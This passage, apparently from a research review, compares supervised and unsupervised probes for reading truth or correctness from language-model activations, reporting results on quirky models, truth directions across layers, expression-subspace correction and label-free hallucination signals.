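| Average over datasets | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

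This experiment compares losses, since all the methods used the same contrast pairs. Logistic regression has a small advantage because, like the supervised probe of Burns and colleagues, it has twice as many weights. The supervised loss does clearly better on average, but most of its lead comes from particular datasets. On subtraction, both unsupervised losses do better than logistic regression.

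The last two columns show a more serious problem. Unsupervised probes are attractive mainly because they can train on questions that nobody can label, but doing so made both methods much worse here. One possible reason is that the correct answer and the model's output agree in Alice's contexts, which strengthens the signal they share. In Bob's contexts they differ, so the methods can pick up the output or the difference between the two characters instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

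Prompt format also had a large effect. With Mistral 7B and a mixture of at least ten templates, CCS fell to −0.01 and PCA to 0.06, while logistic regression on contrast pairs still reached 0.83. When every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, PCA trained on all the data reached 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 of logistic regression. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that training on all the data doesn't always give poor results.

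One advantage of CCS and PCA was that their scores on familiar data predicted their scores after transfer well, whereas supervised probes that did equally well on familiar data varied more after transfer. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore probe the earliest layer whose score is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's.

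Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, to check whether light fine-tuning makes the quirky models unusually easy to probe. The average PGR over all methods fell only from 0.56 to 0.53. But both kinds of fine-tuning teach a model to make a simple error on cue, which may differ from how a model comes to give wrong answers in ordinary training.

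### Truth directions across layers and tasks

A loss can find a direction that transfers only if the activations contain one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used labelled data to look for such directions at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They trained every probe with the same logistic loss, so their results describe the directions and don't compare losses.

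The simplest statements that Poulis and colleagues use place a city in a country. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe already separates true from false almost perfectly, but from layer 4 to layer 10 it labels true negated statements false and false ones true. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. The two-dimensional picture of Bürger and colleagues may therefore describe a transition between layers. A loss that favors high-variance directions would probably find polarity in an early layer and truth in a later one, although Poulis and colleagues did not test this.

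Probes also transferred poorly from short lists to longer, harder ones in statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57 on five-city statements, while one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about the right answer, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. Performance started to drop at three cities.

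Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Longer statements are also harder in these datasets, so length may contribute to the failures.

Adding an instruction before each statement, such as the question "Is the following correct?", also changed the directions. For simple facts, the direction found with this question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Adding the question sometimes helped probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to facts about cities without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

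Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that a direction for correctness does not always transfer between ordinary benchmarks. They took the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers over 50 labelled questions, separately for science questions (ARC-Challenge), school biology (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In two small models, the cosine similarities between these directions were all below 0.15 in absolute value. In a third, the directions partly aligned. A direction from ARC-Challenge helped on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

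Averages over 50 examples are noisy, and noise lowers the cosine similarity even between two estimates of the same direction, so low cosines don't prove that a model has separate notions of correctness. But Vicidomini's results suggest that a single direction works less well on a mixture of subjects. PCA on differences scored 0.062 below a full supervised probe on CounterFact alone, and 0.203 below it on the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA.

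An unsupervised loss could in principle avoid these limits by finding a new direction for each task. The 0.82 on counting shows that such a direction can exist, but the results on quirky models show that the loss may not find it.

### Removing the effect of how an answer must be expressed

A probe may also confuse a model's judgement of an answer with its reply to the question. "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" call for the same judgement of the answer but opposite replies. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate the judgement from the reply in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*.

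They start with a supervised probe, which they call a readout. Its direction $w$ is the difference between the average activations for answers that the benchmark marks as right and as wrong, under the ordinary question. Then they run the same inputs under different instructions and take the differences

$$h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)},$$

where $h_i^{(a)}$ is the final-layer activation for input $i$ under instruction $a$, just before the model replies. They centre these differences and find the directions along which they vary most. These directions, usually about eight, form the "expression subspace". If they are the columns of a matrix $E$, the corrected readout is

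$$w' = (I - EE^\top)\,w,$$

which is $w$ without its component in that subspace.

Estimating $E$ requires no labels, because each difference compares an input with itself. The corrected readout still depends on labels, because $w$ comes from labelled answers.

In an invented example of the correction, each activation has two numbers. The first reflects the judgement, and the second reflects whether the model is about to say "Yes".

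| Candidate answer | Ordinary question | Negated question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (0, 4) |
| Wrong | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (0, −4) |

The readout fitted under the ordinary question points along (1, 2). It scores the right answer 5 and the wrong one −5, but under the negated question these scores become −3 and 3. The differences vary between the two questions only along (0, 1). Removing that direction from the readout leaves (1, 0), which scores the right answer 1 and the wrong one −1 under both questions.

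Jang and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The readout's average AUROC was 0.815 under the ordinary question and 0.650 under the negated one. Removing the subspace raised the latter to 0.802, almost matching the 0.805 of a readout fitted with labels under the negated question. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, where the AUROC fell to 0.174, meaning that the readout usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The correction raised it to 0.829.

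The data used to estimate the subspace excluded the negated correctness question but included negated questions from other tasks, which asked whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe. The corrected readout reached 0.801 when the subspace was estimated from these negated questions alone, compared with 0.733 when it was estimated only from changes of response format, such as "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No". The method therefore needs the relevant kind of change to appear somewhere in the data used to estimate the subspace.

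Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing the directions of greatest overall variation made the readout worse. A more serious concern is that the subspace could contain part of the model's judgement, because the model may actually judge some answers differently when the question changes. The correction still recovered most of the loss when Jang and colleagues used only inputs on which the model expressed the same judgement both times.

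Two simpler remedies also work. Averaging labelled examples from two response formats gave 0.794 under the negated question, so the subspace's advantage is needing fewer labels. The uncorrected readout from a layer halfway through the models scored 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one, which supports Mallen and colleagues' preference for earlier layers.

Jang and colleagues tested no unsupervised loss, but they compared two ways of fitting a supervised readout, logistic regression and the difference of averages. Logistic regression scored slightly higher under the ordinary question, at 0.824. It transferred better to the negated question (0.732 against 0.650) but worse to answers given as "A" or "B" (0.774 against 0.798). Regularisation mattered more than the choice of method. As they weakened it, transfer to a format in which "B" meant correct fell from 0.80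 to 0.62, while the score under the ordinary question fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. This fits the idea that a long weight vector concentrates on a few hard examples, whose peculiarities may not carry over.

They also fitted a readout to the model's own "Yes" and "No" replies instead of benchmark labels. After the correction, it predicted those replies from activations under the negated question with a median AUROC of 0.924. Training this readout requires no correct answers, but it recovers the model's ordinary reply even when that reply is wrong.

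### Label-free signals on new tasks

Supervised probes can fail badly when the task changes, and a label-free signal might then be the better choice. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on answers written by Llama3-8B-Instruct. The two supervised methods were ITI, trained on labelled answers to TruthfulQA, and MIND, trained on automatically labelled text based on Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC.

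| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI (supervised) | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.575 | 0.531 |
| MIND (supervised) | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| CoE-R | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.752 | 0.602 |
| CoE-C | 0.609 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.557 |
| Circe | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.663 |

CoE-R and CoE-C require no training. They measure how far the average activation of an answer moves from one layer to the next and how much its direction changes. Circe adds the probability the model gave to its own words and a measure of how attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens, affects the rest of the layer. Circe uses some labels, because Miao and colleagues chose the weights of its three parts for each subject area using labelled development questions.

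The supervised probes are close to chance almost everywhere, even on TruthfulQA, where ITI was trained on prewritten answers instead of the model's own. Neither probe was trained on labels from the task in its final form, so the table doesn't show whether such labels would help. Jang and colleagues' readout, which was trained on such labels, reached 0.966 on GSM8K, though it used a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a prompt that asked for a judgement.

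The table doesn't compare losses either, because the supervised and label-free methods also differ in their training data and in what they read from the model. The label-free methods don't fit a truth direction. They score answers to different questions against each other, so a signal that only reflected how hard a question was could also do well.

### What activations add to the model's answer

A probe is useful only if it improves on what the model's output already provides. Before replying, a model scores every possible next token, and the difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" ranks statements without a probe. Villuri and colleagues tested this output margin by asking Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from a set of premises.

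The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time and was right half the time. Its output margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so its scores mostly ranked the conclusions correctly and only the threshold was wrong. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A supervised probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964, but comparing the probe with the model's "YES" answers would overstate how much knowledge was hidden, because the margin already contained most of it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

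This correction is the same kind that Burns and colleagues made when they calibrated zero-shot answers, and it confirms that uncalibrated answers are too weak a baseline. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data.

Other work mostly agrees. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points or less over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This is encouraging for contrast pairs, which also compare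 answers to the same question.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes were consistently better calibrated than the confidence models stated in words. Armstrong and colleagues' direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's text. Both baselines are probably weaker than an output margin, since stated confidence is often crude and the probability of a text also depends on how common its words are.

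Jang and colleagues found that activations helped most when the question was negated. Under the ordinary question, the output margin had an AUROC of 0.788 and the readout 0.815. Under the negated question, the margin fell to 0.665, while the corrected readout was 0.802. Villuri and colleagues also found a larger gain, from 0.59 with the margin to 0.70 with the probe, on short navigation puzzles that the model could only partly solve. On longer puzzles, the margin (0.54) and the probe (0.58) did little better than chance.
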